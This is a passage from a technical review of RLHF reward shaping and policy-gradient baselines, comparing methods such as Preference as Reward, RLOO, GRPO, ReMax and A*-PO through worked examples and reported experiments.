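| Method | Separate reference for each prompt | Bounded | Win rate |
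|---|---|---|---|
| Preference as Reward | yes | yes | 70.81% |
| Min-max scaling | no | yes | 66.98% |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th-percentile reference | yes | only from above | 47.56% |
| Unshaped reward | no | no | 0.10% |

Training without reward shaping clearly ruined the model. When asked for slides about chips in aerospace and defence, a policy trained this way produced a meaningless string of technical and celestial words.

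Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest reward seen so far and divides by the range. It uses no reference for individual prompts, yet it came within four points of the best method. It also beat the log-sigmoid run, which did have a reference for each prompt. These results suggest that bounding the reward accounts for much more of the gain than centring does.

Other runs tested the centring directly. An uncentred sigmoid, σ(r), did much worse than Preference as Reward with a single reference, and an uncentred hyperbolic tangent did worse than a centred one. Fu and colleagues also tried a steeper sigmoid with its midpoint three points above the reference. The policy learned slowly at first and later began to hack the reward. Shifting the midpoint this way amounts to setting the reference too high, although the steeper slope may also have contributed to the result.

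As in the log-sigmoid ablation, the uncentred versions used zero as the reference, which is an arbitrary point on the reward model's scale. A comparison with σ(r − c), where c is the initial policy's average reward over the whole dataset, would isolate the effect of the per-prompt reference. Fu and colleagues do not report this comparison, but the strong results of min-max scaling suggest that σ(r − c) might do well.

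As noted earlier, one reference worked about as well as ten. This may be because the formula averages the sigmoids instead of taking the sigmoid of an average, so the reward from one randomly drawn reference is an unbiased estimate of the reward from infinitely many. In a one-epoch run, each prompt is used only once, so an unrepresentative reference cannot repeatedly distort the training signal. The bound also limits the error from a single reference. If the reference scores 2 points too low, a response that should have received 0.5 gets 0.88, whereas plain subtraction would add the full 2 points to the reward.

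### A very weak KL penalty

The main runs used a KL coefficient of 0.005, half the lower end of the range Lambert describes as common. A penalty this weak does little to stop a policy trained on unshaped rewards from hacking the reward model. When Fu and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 without reshaping the reward, the win rate improved and the proxy reward fell. Capping the reward had a similar effect.

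Passing the reward through a bounding curve strengthens the KL penalty even when β is unchanged. Where the curve's slope is s, it multiplies small differences in reward by s, so the penalty acts as if its coefficient were β/s. In the unshaped run, the coefficient is 0.005 throughout. With the sigmoid, the effective coefficient is 0.02 at the reference, where the slope is 0.25, and 0.28 for a response 4 points above the reference, where the slope is 0.018.

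The same calculation may explain why the log-sigmoid did so badly here when it had worked for Wang and colleagues. If its 85th-percentile reference is 2 points above the initial mean, the response in the last example is only 2 points above that reference. The slope there is 0.12 and the effective coefficient is 0.042, nearly seven times weaker than under Preference as Reward. Wang and colleagues trained their log-sigmoid policies for helpfulness with β between about 0.02 and 0.14, at least four times the value in this test.

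Min-max scaling is a linear rescaling, equivalent to a larger β, except that the observed minimum and maximum drift during training. If the scores spanned 20 points, it would turn a coefficient of 0.005 into 0.1. Min-max scaling, the second-best method in the table, may therefore be little more than ordinary PPO with a sensible KL penalty. Fu and colleagues did not tune β separately for each method or compare policies at equal KL distance, so the 70-point gap between their method and the unshaped reward mostly reflects how badly the unshaped run was configured for long training.

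They acknowledge that Preference as Reward does little for peak performance, measured by the win rate of the best checkpoint, because an unshaped run also passes through a good policy before it deteriorates. The main gain is that the policy stays good for longer, so the practitioner doesn't have to stop training at the right moment. In runs extended to two epochs, Preference as Reward's win rate held steady during the second epoch, while the win rates of min-max scaling and of WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, declined.

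A policy can keep gaining bounded reward after the reward model stops being trustworthy. Fu and colleagues found that the predicted preference tracks the judge's win rate only up to about 0.8. A preference of 0.8 means a response scores about 1.4 points above the reference, where the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope.

### Other models and algorithms

Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the helpful half of the Anthropic dialogues with four base models, using GPT-5-nano as the judge. With PPO, training on unshaped rewards eventually failed on Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On Gemma2-9B the win rate fell to zero, while the policies trained on the bounded reward remained stable. On Qwen3-4B-Base no run collapsed, and the choice of reward made little difference. Results were also mixed with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler relative of PPO that doesn't limit each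 update. The unshaped Gemma2-2B run ended at 0.40, compared with about 0.74 for the bounded reward, but Llama was stable with either reward.

The effects under GRPO were mostly weak. Training was stable with both rewards on Gemma2-2B, and both led to mild reward hacking on Gemma2-9B. On Qwen, the unshaped reward finished slightly ahead, with a win rate of 0.84 against 0.81, but the test set has only 256 prompts, so the difference could easily be chance. The exception was Llama, where the win rate with the unshaped reward fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 during training. The bounded reward slowed this decline, and the win rate ended near 0.62. Direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model during training, reached 0.74 on the same model.

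GRPO's normalisation probably undoes part of the bounding. If a group contains two responses, 4 and 5 points above the reference, the sigmoid shrinks the gap between them from 1 to 0.011. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages are 1 and −1, as they would be with raw rewards. In a larger group, the sigmoid still affects the spacing. Three responses that are 0, 4 and 8 points above the reference get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22 from raw rewards, and −1.41, 0.67 and 0.74 after the sigmoid. The policy still learns to avoid the worst response but learns almost no preference for the 8-point response over the 4-point one. In a critic-based algorithm, the sigmoid also makes updates smaller when every response to a prompt scores highly, but GRPO's normalisation removes this effect.

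To check the automatic judge, GPT-5-nano, two of the paper's authors rated 200 comparisons between the SFT model and Gemma2-2B policies trained with PPO on the bounded reward. They preferred the trained policy in 70.0% and 71.5% of cases, and agreed with each other 78% of the time. The judge preferred it in 68.5%. The similar win rates support the judge's overall estimate for the method, but the sample contained no responses from unshaped runs, so people have not confirmed the judge's comparison between bounded-reward and unshaped runs.

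### The variance theorem

Fu and colleagues attribute the stability of their method partly to a theorem about the return, the discounted sum of per-token rewards that the critic learns to predict. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, the theorem bounds the return's variance:

Var(return) ≤ 1/(1 − γ)².

The proof uses only the bounds on the reward. With these bounds, the return must lie between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), and a quantity confined to an interval of width w has a variance of at most w²/4. The proof does not depend on centring, so the theorem also holds for an uncentred sigmoid, even though that sigmoid trained a much worse policy.

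The bound is also too loose to be informative. With γ = 0.999, the setting in the main runs, it allows a variance of up to 1,000,000. The shaped reward is given once, at the last token, and lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 0.25.

The critic's loss was lower and steadier with the bounded reward, but this loss is a squared error, so it depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing every reward by 10 would divide the loss by 100 without making the returns any easier to predict. A fairer measure would be the share of the returns' variance that the critic explains.

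The January 2026 version of the paper adds a theorem showing that σ(r − r_ref) gives the least noisy policy gradient among a class of rewards that all average σ(r − r_ref) for a given response. The theorem therefore proves that using a probability as the reward is less noisy than using a coin flip with that probability. It does not compare the sigmoid with the raw reward or the plain centred reward, because those have different averages.

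Bounding can undo part of what centring achieves. Plain subtraction starts the average reward at 0, but the sigmoid moves it to 0.5. The critic in these experiments started as a copy of the reward model, so it had to learn the new level and scale. Subtracting 0.5 from the sigmoid would return the starting average to 0 without changing the optimal policy, provided γ is 1. The centred hyperbolic tangent already starts at 0, but it is four times as steep there as the sigmoid.

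### Ranking a response among the initial policy's

The sigmoid still treats the size of a reward gap as a measure of how strongly people would prefer one response. Other methods use only the order of the rewards. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward with a *calibrated reward*, the share of initial-policy responses that the new response outscores, counting ties as half. This resembles Preference as Reward with an infinitely steep sigmoid.

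The table uses the same four reference scores on prompt A (9, 10, 10 and 11) to show the reward each of five possible responses would receive under each method. The log-sigmoid row uses a reference of 11, to represent a good response.

| Reward the RL algorithm receives | Score 9 | Score 10 | Score 11 | Score 13 | Score 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the initial-policy mean | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
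| Log-sigmoid, reference 11 | −2.13 | −1.31 | −0.69 | −0.13 | −0.0001 |
| Preference as Reward | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Share of references beaten | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 | 1 |

Adding 100 to every score, including the reference scores, would not change the table, but doubling every score would change every row except the last. Balashankar and colleagues prove that any strictly increasing transformation of the reward leaves the rank unchanged, so using the rank removes differences between prompts in scale as well as offset. They scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and found such differences, with the relation between score and rank varying by prompt.

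Because ranking discards the size of the gaps between scores, it can exaggerate small differences. If the initial policy's responses to a prompt are all about equally good, with scores between 9.99 and 10.01, ranking spreads them over the whole range from 0 to 1, and the policy learns from what may be noise. Preference as Reward would give each of them about 0.5. Ranking also gives the maximum reward to any response that beats every stored sample, so the policy gains nothing by improving further.

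If no two responses to a prompt share a score, the ranks of the initial policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, regardless of the reward model. The optimal policy's win rate and KL divergence therefore depend only on β and can be calculated before training. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would beat the initial one about 90% of the time by the reward model's scores, at a KL divergence of about 1.3. With raw rewards, both numbers also depend on the prompt and the reward model.

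The rank has to be estimated, so Balashankar and colleagues stored 100 samples per prompt. Their error bound implies a 95% probability that all the estimated ranks for a given prompt are within 0.14 of the true ones. With a single sample, the estimated rank can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

They trained PaLM-2 S policies with PPO and compared win rates at equal KL divergence, using a larger reward model as the judge. Training on the rank gave better results than training on the raw reward or with several other methods on the Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness tasks, and matched the best of them on Reddit summaries. It performed about as well as GRPO, without needing extra responses from the current policy.

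Applying a further curve to the rank can adapt training to how people will use the model. Training on the logarithm of the rank teaches the policy to imitate best-of-n sampling. If users will sample four responses and keep the best, a curve that rises steeply near the top works better, because only the best response counts. Balashankar and colleagues report gains of up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summaries over the best competing method in that setting. Against attackers who retry until the model gives a harmful answer, a curve that concentrates on the lowest ranks improved the worst-case win rate by up to 5%.

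### Ranks and the optimal soft value

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the even spread of the ranks to solve a different problem. The optimal soft value V\* is an average of exponentials, which rare high scores can dominate. For rewards with a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. For ranks, no estimate is necessary:

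Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β · (exp(1/β) − 1), so V\* = β log Z ≈ 1 + β log β.

At β = 0.1, V\* is 0.77 on every prompt. Because this value is known, the policy can be trained by simple regression on stored responses, with no policy gradient. Training adjusts the policy until β · log(π/π₀) equals each response's rank minus V\*. Responses that outrank more than 77% of the initial policy's become more likely, by a factor of 10 at most, and the others become less likely. The stored reference scores determine the rank, and V\* is the baseline subtracted from it.

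When the training responses came from the initial policy itself, performance rose steadily with the number of reference responses, as we would expect if a finer ranking carries more information. When the training responses came from a stronger model, one to three references were nearly enough. Most of those responses outscore anything the initial policy writes, so extra references rarely change their rank.

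The experiments compared the method with direct preference optimisation, SimPO (which adjusts for length) and REBEL (which trains on the difference between two rewards), all of which learn from pairs of responses. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates in per cent.

| Starting model and data | Rank-based | DPO | SimPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 50.6 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
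| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8 | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 44.4 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 |

REBEL is the most informative comparison because it uses reward differences, which cancel any constant added to the rewards but remain unbounded. The rank-based method beat REBEL by 4 to 10 points. The bounded reward may not be responsible for this gain, because the rank-based method also learns from single responses, while REBEL needs pairs. Matrenok and colleagues did not test an unbounded centred reward in the same regression.

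The Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, which had the largest of these gains, had an unadjusted win rate of 65.6%. That was almost 16 points above its length-controlled win rate, which suggests that it wrote long answers. The paper's detailed analysis found little length bias in the rank-based method, but the example it presents is the Llama model trained on Magpie-Air, whose two win rates were only 6 points apart.

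## Experiments comparing baselines from the initial and the current policy

A reference reward stored before RL measures the initial policy, which training then changes. The main alternatives estimate the current policy's reward, using extra responses, the rest of the batch or a learned critic. Early RLHF projects mostly copied PPO and its critic. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, later projects turned to simpler methods that need no critic and use less memory.

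Several teams have compared these baselines on human-preference rewards, but the newest work on values stored from an earlier policy mostly uses problems with checkable answers.

### One batch under each baseline

In the earlier worked example, the initial policy's stored samples averaged 10 on prompt A and 0 on prompt B. Suppose training has since raised the policy's average on A to 11 and left its average on B unchanged. The current policy writes four responses to each prompt. They score 13, 12, 11 and 8 on A, and 1, 1, −1 and −1 on B. We leave out the KL penalty.

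ReMax (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the score of a "greedy" response, made of the policy's most probable tokens, and does not train on that response. If the greedy responses score 12 on prompt A and 1 on prompt B, ReMax subtracts 12 from the score of each response to A and 1 from the score of each response to B.

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied **RLOO** to RLHF. RLOO subtracts the average score of the other responses to the same prompt from each response's score. For the response that scored 13, the other three average 10.33, so its weight is 2.67.

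**GRPO** subtracts the average of all four scores and divides by their standard deviation, which is 1.87 on A and 1 on B.

REINFORCE++ subtracts the average of the whole batch, 5.5, and divides by the batch's standard deviation, 5.7. The basic version would draw one response from each of eight prompts, but the arithmetic is the same. The REINFORCE++ Baseline variant subtracts each prompt's group average, then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

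PPO's critic predicts a score from the prompt, say 10.5 for A and 0.5 for B. With λ = 1, the first token's weight is the actual score minus this prediction.

| Baseline | A: 13 | A: 12 | A: 11 | A: 8 | B: 1 | B: −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored initial-policy mean | 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| ReMax | 1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| RLOO | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0 | −4 | 1.33 | −1.33 |
| GRPO | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0 | −1.60 | 1 | −1 |
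| REINFORCE++ | 1.32 | 1.14 | 0.96 | 0.44 | −0.79 | −1.14 |
| REINFORCE++ Baseline | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | −2 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| PPO's critic | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The stored mean is one point too low on A, so the response that scored the current average still gets a positive weight. ReMax's baseline is too high here because its greedy responses happened to score well. GRPO gives nearly equal weights to the best responses on A and B, although the one on A beat its group's average by twice as much. Only basic REINFORCE++ reinforces the worst response to A and discourages the best ones to B, because it leaves the prompt offset in place.

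### Sampling, memory and time

A critic uses a lot of memory because the program has to train it. Li and colleagues estimate that training a network takes over four times as much GPU memory as running it, and that the critic accounts for roughly half of PPO's memory use. The conference version, *ReMax* (2024), reports that removing the critic cuts memory use by about 46% for a 7-billion-parameter model. A stored reference reward saves this memory only if it replaces the critic. Shen and colleagues used both, so their method needed as much memory as ordinary PPO, and more sampling.

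| Baseline | Extra responses | Extra network to train |
|---|---|---|
| Stored initial-policy mean | k per prompt, once, before RL | none |
| ReMax | one per prompt at every visit | none |
| RLOO and GRPO | several per prompt at every visit, all used for training | none |
| REINFORCE++ (basic) | none | none |
| PPO's critic | none | one, usually as large as the policy |

With k = 5, a stored mean requires five extra responses per prompt in total, while ReMax requires one each time training uses the prompt. Storing the mean therefore requires fewer responses only after the fifth pass through the data. It can take less time even with fewer passes, because the program can generate all the responses for the stored means in parallel before training. But the prompts must be known in advance, and any prompt added later needs its own reference samples.

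Li and colleagues timed PPO and ReMax on Llama 2 7B with four A100 GPUs, moving some data off the GPUs to save memory. In each iteration, PPO took 5.1 seconds to generate text and 52.9 seconds to compute gradients, while ReMax took 10.6 and 25.8 seconds. An epoch took 6.0 hours with PPO and 2.8 hours with ReMax. Replacing the greedy response with a stored score would save about 5 of ReMax's 36 seconds per iteration, or 15%. The saving would be larger for long responses, where generation takes more of the time.

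### Early tests of ReMax and RLOO

Li and colleagues first trained OPT-1.3B, a small language model from Meta, on Anthropic's dialogues. Without a baseline, policy-gradient training barely improved the reward and produced far larger gradients than ReMax.

The rewards in this test ranged from about −9 to −3, so a baseline of zero was a poor choice from the start. Subtracting the initial policy's stored mean reward would also have removed most of this offset from zero. The test therefore shows that a policy gradient can fail without a baseline when rewards are far from zero, but not that the baseline has to come from the current policy.

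The paper also gives a proof that ReMax's baseline reduces noise for a prompt with two possible one-token responses, when the better one has a probability of at most 50%. The proof works for positive rewards but can fail for negative ones. Suppose the better response scores −1 with a probability of 25% and the worse one scores −10. The least noisy baseline is then −3.25. ReMax subtracts the greedy response's score of −10, which is about twice as far from −3.25 as zero is. The noise above the minimum is therefore over four times as large as it would be with no baseline.

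On Llama 2 7B, ReMax and PPO both raised the average reward across three random seeds from 0.27 to 5.13. With GPT-4 as the judge, ReMax's answer beat PPO's on 512 of 805 AlpacaEval questions (63.6%). However, ReMax's responses on the dialogue test set averaged 178 tokens and PPO's 132, and the GPT-4 comparison did not adjust for length. Since the rewards were equal, the evidence that ReMax can match PPO with fewer computing resources is stronger than the evidence that it improves quality.

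Ahmadian and colleagues compared more baselines in 2024. They trained Pythia 6.9B on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues, and Llama 7B on the dialogues. They used GPT-4 to judge each policy's responses against those in the dataset on 1,000 test prompts. The table shows win rates in per cent.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogues, Pythia | Dialogues, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
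| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, moving average of all rewards | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token-level policy gradient with a critic | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The REINFORCE run used the average of all rewards so far in training as the baseline for every prompt. This baseline cannot remove reward differences between prompts, which a critic can learn, yet the run did at least as well as the one with a critic. With 1,000 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gaps between these two runs are mostly within sampling error. If large reward differences between prompts had been damaging training, the run with the critic should have done clearly better.

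RLOO beat the moving average by 3.5 to 9.7 points. Part of that gain may come from its baseline, but RLOO also trained on two or four times as many responses per step. A better estimate of the baseline seems to have added little by itself. Going from two responses to four cuts the variance of the weights by a third and doubles the training data, but the average win rate across the three settings rose only from 61.3% to 61.9%.

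Ahmadian and colleagues attribute such results to the policy's strong starting point. After supervised fine-tuning, the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so they argue that gradient noise is less of a problem than in other kinds of RL. In their PPO runs, fewer than 5% of the loss terms reached the clipping limit on average, and removing clipping slightly improved performance.

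The PPO results may be due more to a failed run than to the critic. On the Llama dialogues, PPO's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the policy gradient with a critic and 60.6 for RLOO with four responses. Rewards also fell steadily as the team lowered λ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Both results fit the earlier calculation that a positive reward offset favours ending responses early when λ is below 1. The team did not run PPO with a reference reward, which would have tested this explanation.

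### Per-prompt baselines against a batch average

Hu and colleagues (2025) compared methods using 20,000 training prompts. Basic REINFORCE++, which does not remove prompt offsets, matched GRPO on a chat benchmark. The variant that removes them gives a closer comparison. The last column averages two mathematics and two programming tests.

| Method | Chat score | Response length, tokens | Mathematics and programming |
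|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 46.7 | 832 | 85.5 |
| REINFORCE++ Baseline | 44.2 | 834 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 46.8 | 860 | 83.5 |
| RLOO | 44.6 | 866 | 82.7 |
| ReMax | 45.1 | 805 | 84.1 |

Subtracting each prompt's group average lowered both scores by about 2.4 points. Hu and colleagues argue that a separate baseline for each prompt makes the policy overfit its training prompts and speeds up reward hacking. If they are right, a stored reference reward could cause the same problems, since it also gives each prompt its own baseline.

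But the experiment doesn't isolate the baseline's effect. Basic REINFORCE++ uses one response from each prompt, while the variant uses several, so its batches cover fewer prompts at the same size. Hu and colleagues attribute part of the overfitting to the repeated responses. A stored reference reward would avoid that problem because it needs only one new response per prompt. The results table also has no error estimates and no PPO run.

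During training, GRPO achieved higher rewards than REINFORCE++ but moved away from the initial policy much faster. The researchers interpret this as reward hacking because the two methods' chat scores were nearly equal. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, which could contribute because it enlarges small differences in reward.

The clearest sign of overfitting comes from a deliberately small experiment with checkable answers. The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and tested it on the 2025 problems. GRPO reached 95% on the training problems but only 0.4% on the test problems, even with 16 attempts at each. REINFORCE++ reached 71% on the training problems and 40% on the test problems with 16 attempts. The GRPO policy's answers had shrunk to an average of 30 tokens, which suggests that it had memorised the solutions.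 This kind of memorisation is less of a risk in ordinary RLHF, which uses thousands of prompts.

### A\*-PO: a value stored before training

None of those comparisons includes a baseline from the initial policy. Brantley and colleagues built A\*-PO around one. It has two stages.

1. For each training prompt, the initial policy writes N responses. The program scores them and stores V̂\*, the sample estimate of the optimal soft value, calculated with a coefficient β₁.
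2. During RL, the current policy writes one response per prompt. The program adjusts the policy by least squares, making β₂ · log(π/π₀) closer to r − V̂\*.

In the main experiments, N was 8, β₁ was 0.5 and β₂ was 0.001. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The second stage looks like a different kind of training from a policy gradient, but its first update on each batch is almost the same. The loss for one response is [β₂ · log(π/π₀) − (r − V̂\*)]². Differentiating it and moving downhill changes the parameters in the direction

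2β₂ · (r − V̂\* − β₂ · log(π/π₀)) · ∇ log π.

Apart from the factor 2β₂, this is the policy gradient with V̂\* as the baseline and a KL penalty in the reward. A\*-PO is therefore a fairly direct test of a baseline stored before training.

Suppose the initial policy solves a problem in 2 of 8 attempts. The stored value is then 0.48, so a correct answer gets a weight of about 0.52 and a wrong one −0.48. To fit the target for a correct answer exactly, the policy would have to raise that answer's log-probability by 523. This is impossible if the answer already had a reasonable chance of appearing, so training never gets near an exact fit. The mismatch arises because β₁ is 500 times as large as β₂. The team chose a large β₁ to get a smoother estimate of the value and a small β₂ so that training could optimize reward more freely.

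The main experiments trained Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They compared A\*-PO with PPO, GRPO with two responses per prompt, and REBEL, which fits the reward difference between two responses. Accuracy below is the average of the separate scores on four mathematics tests. Memory is the peak share of GPU memory used, and the time for A\*-PO includes offline sampling.

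| Model | Method | Accuracy | Hours | Memory | KL from initial policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | PPO | 32.4% | 10.8 | 43% | 0.151 |
| | GRPO | 33.5% | 15.0 | 42% | 0.091 |
| | REBEL | 33.2% | 10.3 | 63% | 0.098 |
| | A\*-PO | 33.6% | 6.9 | 42% | 0.069 |
| 3B | PPO | 37.8% | 13.6 | 55% | 0.111 |
| | GRPO | 38.6% | 18.3 | 50% | 0.102 |
| | REBEL | 39.8% | 12.9 | 74% | 0.099 |
| | A\*-PO | 38.9% | 8.8 | 49% | 0.082 |
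| 7B | PPO | 48.7% | 20.5 | 93% | 0.133 |
| | GRPO | 49.1% | 20.2 | 78% | 0.172 |
| | REBEL | 50.2% | 14.7 | 99% | 0.124 |
| | A\*-PO | 50.3% | 11.0 | 77% | 0.078 |

The methods were close in accuracy, and A\*-PO was the fastest at every model size. The paper's headline memory saving of over 30% holds only against REBEL on the two smaller models. A\*-PO used 1–2% less memory than GRPO, and its saving over PPO grew from 2% on the smallest model to 17% on the largest.

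A\*-PO also stayed closest to the initial policy, reaching similar accuracy at a smaller KL divergence. This counts in its favour, but GRPO performed about twice as many updates, which gave it more opportunity to drift. GRPO's extra updates and responses also account for much of the difference in time.

On longer reasoning, A\*-PO reached about the same average accuracy as PPO and GRPO in less training time. The experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, trained on 5,000 problems with responses of up to about 16,000 tokens. Average accuracy on four competition tests rose from 15.2% to 21.6% with A\*-PO, 21.5% with PPO and 21.0% with GRPO. Training took 49 hours with A\*-PO, 88 with PPO and 90 with GRPO. With 32 attempts at each problem, the PPO model solved 55.0% and the A\*-PO model 50.8%.

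### How many offline samples, and which average

Brantley and colleagues varied N, the number of offline samples per problem, from 1 to 32 on the 3-billion-parameter model. Training reward rose almost steadily with N, while test accuracy levelled off at around eight samples. Generating eight samples for each of 7,500 problems requires 60,000 responses before RL begins.

The stored samples can also identify problems that are too hard. Removing every problem that the initial policy failed in all eight attempts cut training time by 28% and gave the highest test accuracy of any run in that experiment. The filter is imprecise, because the policy has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts at a problem it solves 10% of the time.

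The most relevant experiment varied β₁. When β₁ is infinite, V̂\* is the initial policy's mean reward, which is the quantity that Shen and colleagues subtract. Both training reward and test accuracy improved as β₁ fell from infinity towards 1/8, so the plain mean was the weakest of the stored baselines tested. In the example with two correct answers out of eight, lowering β₁ from infinity to 1/8 raises the stored baseline from 0.25 to 0.83.

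This could happen because the policy improves. Once its success rate on that problem passes 36%, a baseline of 0.48 is closer to the current mean than one of 0.25. A higher baseline also makes a policy less likely to commit to whatever it has sampled, as in the bandit experiments. Brantley and colleagues warn that V̂\* may be too optimistic if β₁ is even smaller, since the estimate would approach 1 for any problem the initial policy solved even once.

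### OAPL: refreshing the value with a lagged policy

In A\*-PO, the stored value and the KL reference stay fixed throughout training. OAPL, which Ritter and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses the same regression but periodically replaces the policy used for both. A copy of the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, and the program estimates V̂\* from that group. The trained policy learns from these responses for L updates, while the KL term keeps it close to the copy. The program then replaces the copy's weights with the trained policy's, discards the old responses and repeats the process.

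The team tested OAPL with Qwen3-4B-Thinking on competition mathematics, refreshing the copy every 50 updates. GRPO used samples at most one update old and corrected the mismatch with probability ratios. OAPL scored higher on all three sets of test problems. Its outputs also stayed varied, whereas GRPO's entropy, a measure of that variety, collapsed. OAPL's training remained stable when the team refreshed the copy only every 100 updates.

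These results provide little evidence about the choice of baseline. The team tried β₁ values of 1 and 5 for the mathematics runs. If half a group's answers are correct, these values give baselines of 0.62 and 0.52, close to the group average of 0.5. OAPL's advantage is therefore more likely to come from its loss, its KL term or its infrequent refreshes than from its baseline. Neither method penalised distance from the original model.

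The programming experiment used older samples. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote eight responses to each training problem, and the team dropped the problems the model never solved. The first round of training lasted one epoch, about 400 updates, and the samples, the stored value and the KL reference all came from the initial policy throughout. The second round lasted four epochs and used the improved model's new responses to 4,000 problems.

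The final OAPL model matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder, which another team had trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO, on 279 programming problems. OAPL used about 200,000 training responses and DeepCoder about 650,000, or 580,000 if its shorter early responses are counted as half a response each. Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four checkpoints and could not reproduce DeepCoder's published accuracy of 60.6%, so the reduction in training responses is more convincing than the small lead in accuracy.

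### A stored value that follows the policy

A program can also update the stored value during training, as *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (SPO) does by keeping a running estimate of the reward for each prompt. The policy writes one response, and the program subtracts the estimate from the response's reward before updating the estimate. This order keeps the baseline independent of the response. SPO then normalises the results across the batch, much like REINFORCE++ Baseline, but without sampling a group of responses to each prompt.

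*SPO++* (2026), an extension for systems that generate responses while training continues, gives the update rule. Each prompt has a success count a and a failure count f, and its estimated value is a/(a + f). After each response, the program multiplies both counts by a retention factor ρ and adds 1 to the one that matches the outcome. The factor depends on how far the policy has changed, so evidence from a very different policy can count for less.

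Suppose the counts start at 2 successes and 6 failures, the initial policy's record in the earlier example, and ρ is fixed at 0.9. The first baseline is 0.25. If the next response succeeds, the counts become 2.8 and 5.4, and the baseline rises to 0.34. The total count eventually settles at 10, so the estimate is roughly an average over the last ten visits. In a run that visits each prompt once per epoch, some of those results would be many epochs old.

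When a task takes a long time, the policy and the baseline estimate may both change before the response is finished. *SPO++* freezes the baseline when the program sends the request and credits the outcome to the policy version that produced it.

The counts work only for rewards of 0 or 1. For a reward model's scores, a program could keep a decaying average instead, starting from the initial policy's mean. This average would remove the prompt offset starting with the first update and, unlike a fixed reference reward, would then follow the policy's improvement.

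### Equal compute and equal KL

None of these studies compares a fixed initial-policy mean with a group baseline at both equal compute and equal KL divergence. A\*-PO's test of an infinite β₁ used this mean but compared it with other stored values. Balashankar and colleagues matched KL divergence when comparing their method with GRPO, but they trained on ranks, which are bounded, rather than on a plain centred reward.

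Group size could determine which baseline does better in such a comparison. Suppose the initial policy solves a problem 25% of the time and the stored mean comes from eight samples. If the current success rate is p, the stored mean's expected squared error is 0.023 + (p − 0.25)². In a group of two, RLOO's baseline is the score of one other response, with an expected squared error of p(1 − p). The stored mean is then more accurate until the policy solves the problem 69% of the time. In a group of eight, RLOO's baseline averages seven other responses, and the stored mean is more accurate only until the success rate reaches 34%. Brantley and colleagues used groups of two for GRPO, which is close to the weakest group baseline possible.

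The experiments on A\*-PO and OAPL also do not test the original reason for subtracting a reference reward, which was to remove arbitrary offsets between prompts. Their answer checker uses the same two scores on every prompt, so the baseline adjusts only for real differences in difficulty. With a reward model trained on human preferences, a few unusually high scores among eight samples could dominate V̂\*. A fair test for RLHF would use such a reward model, count the offline responses in the compute budget, and compare the policies at several KL distances.
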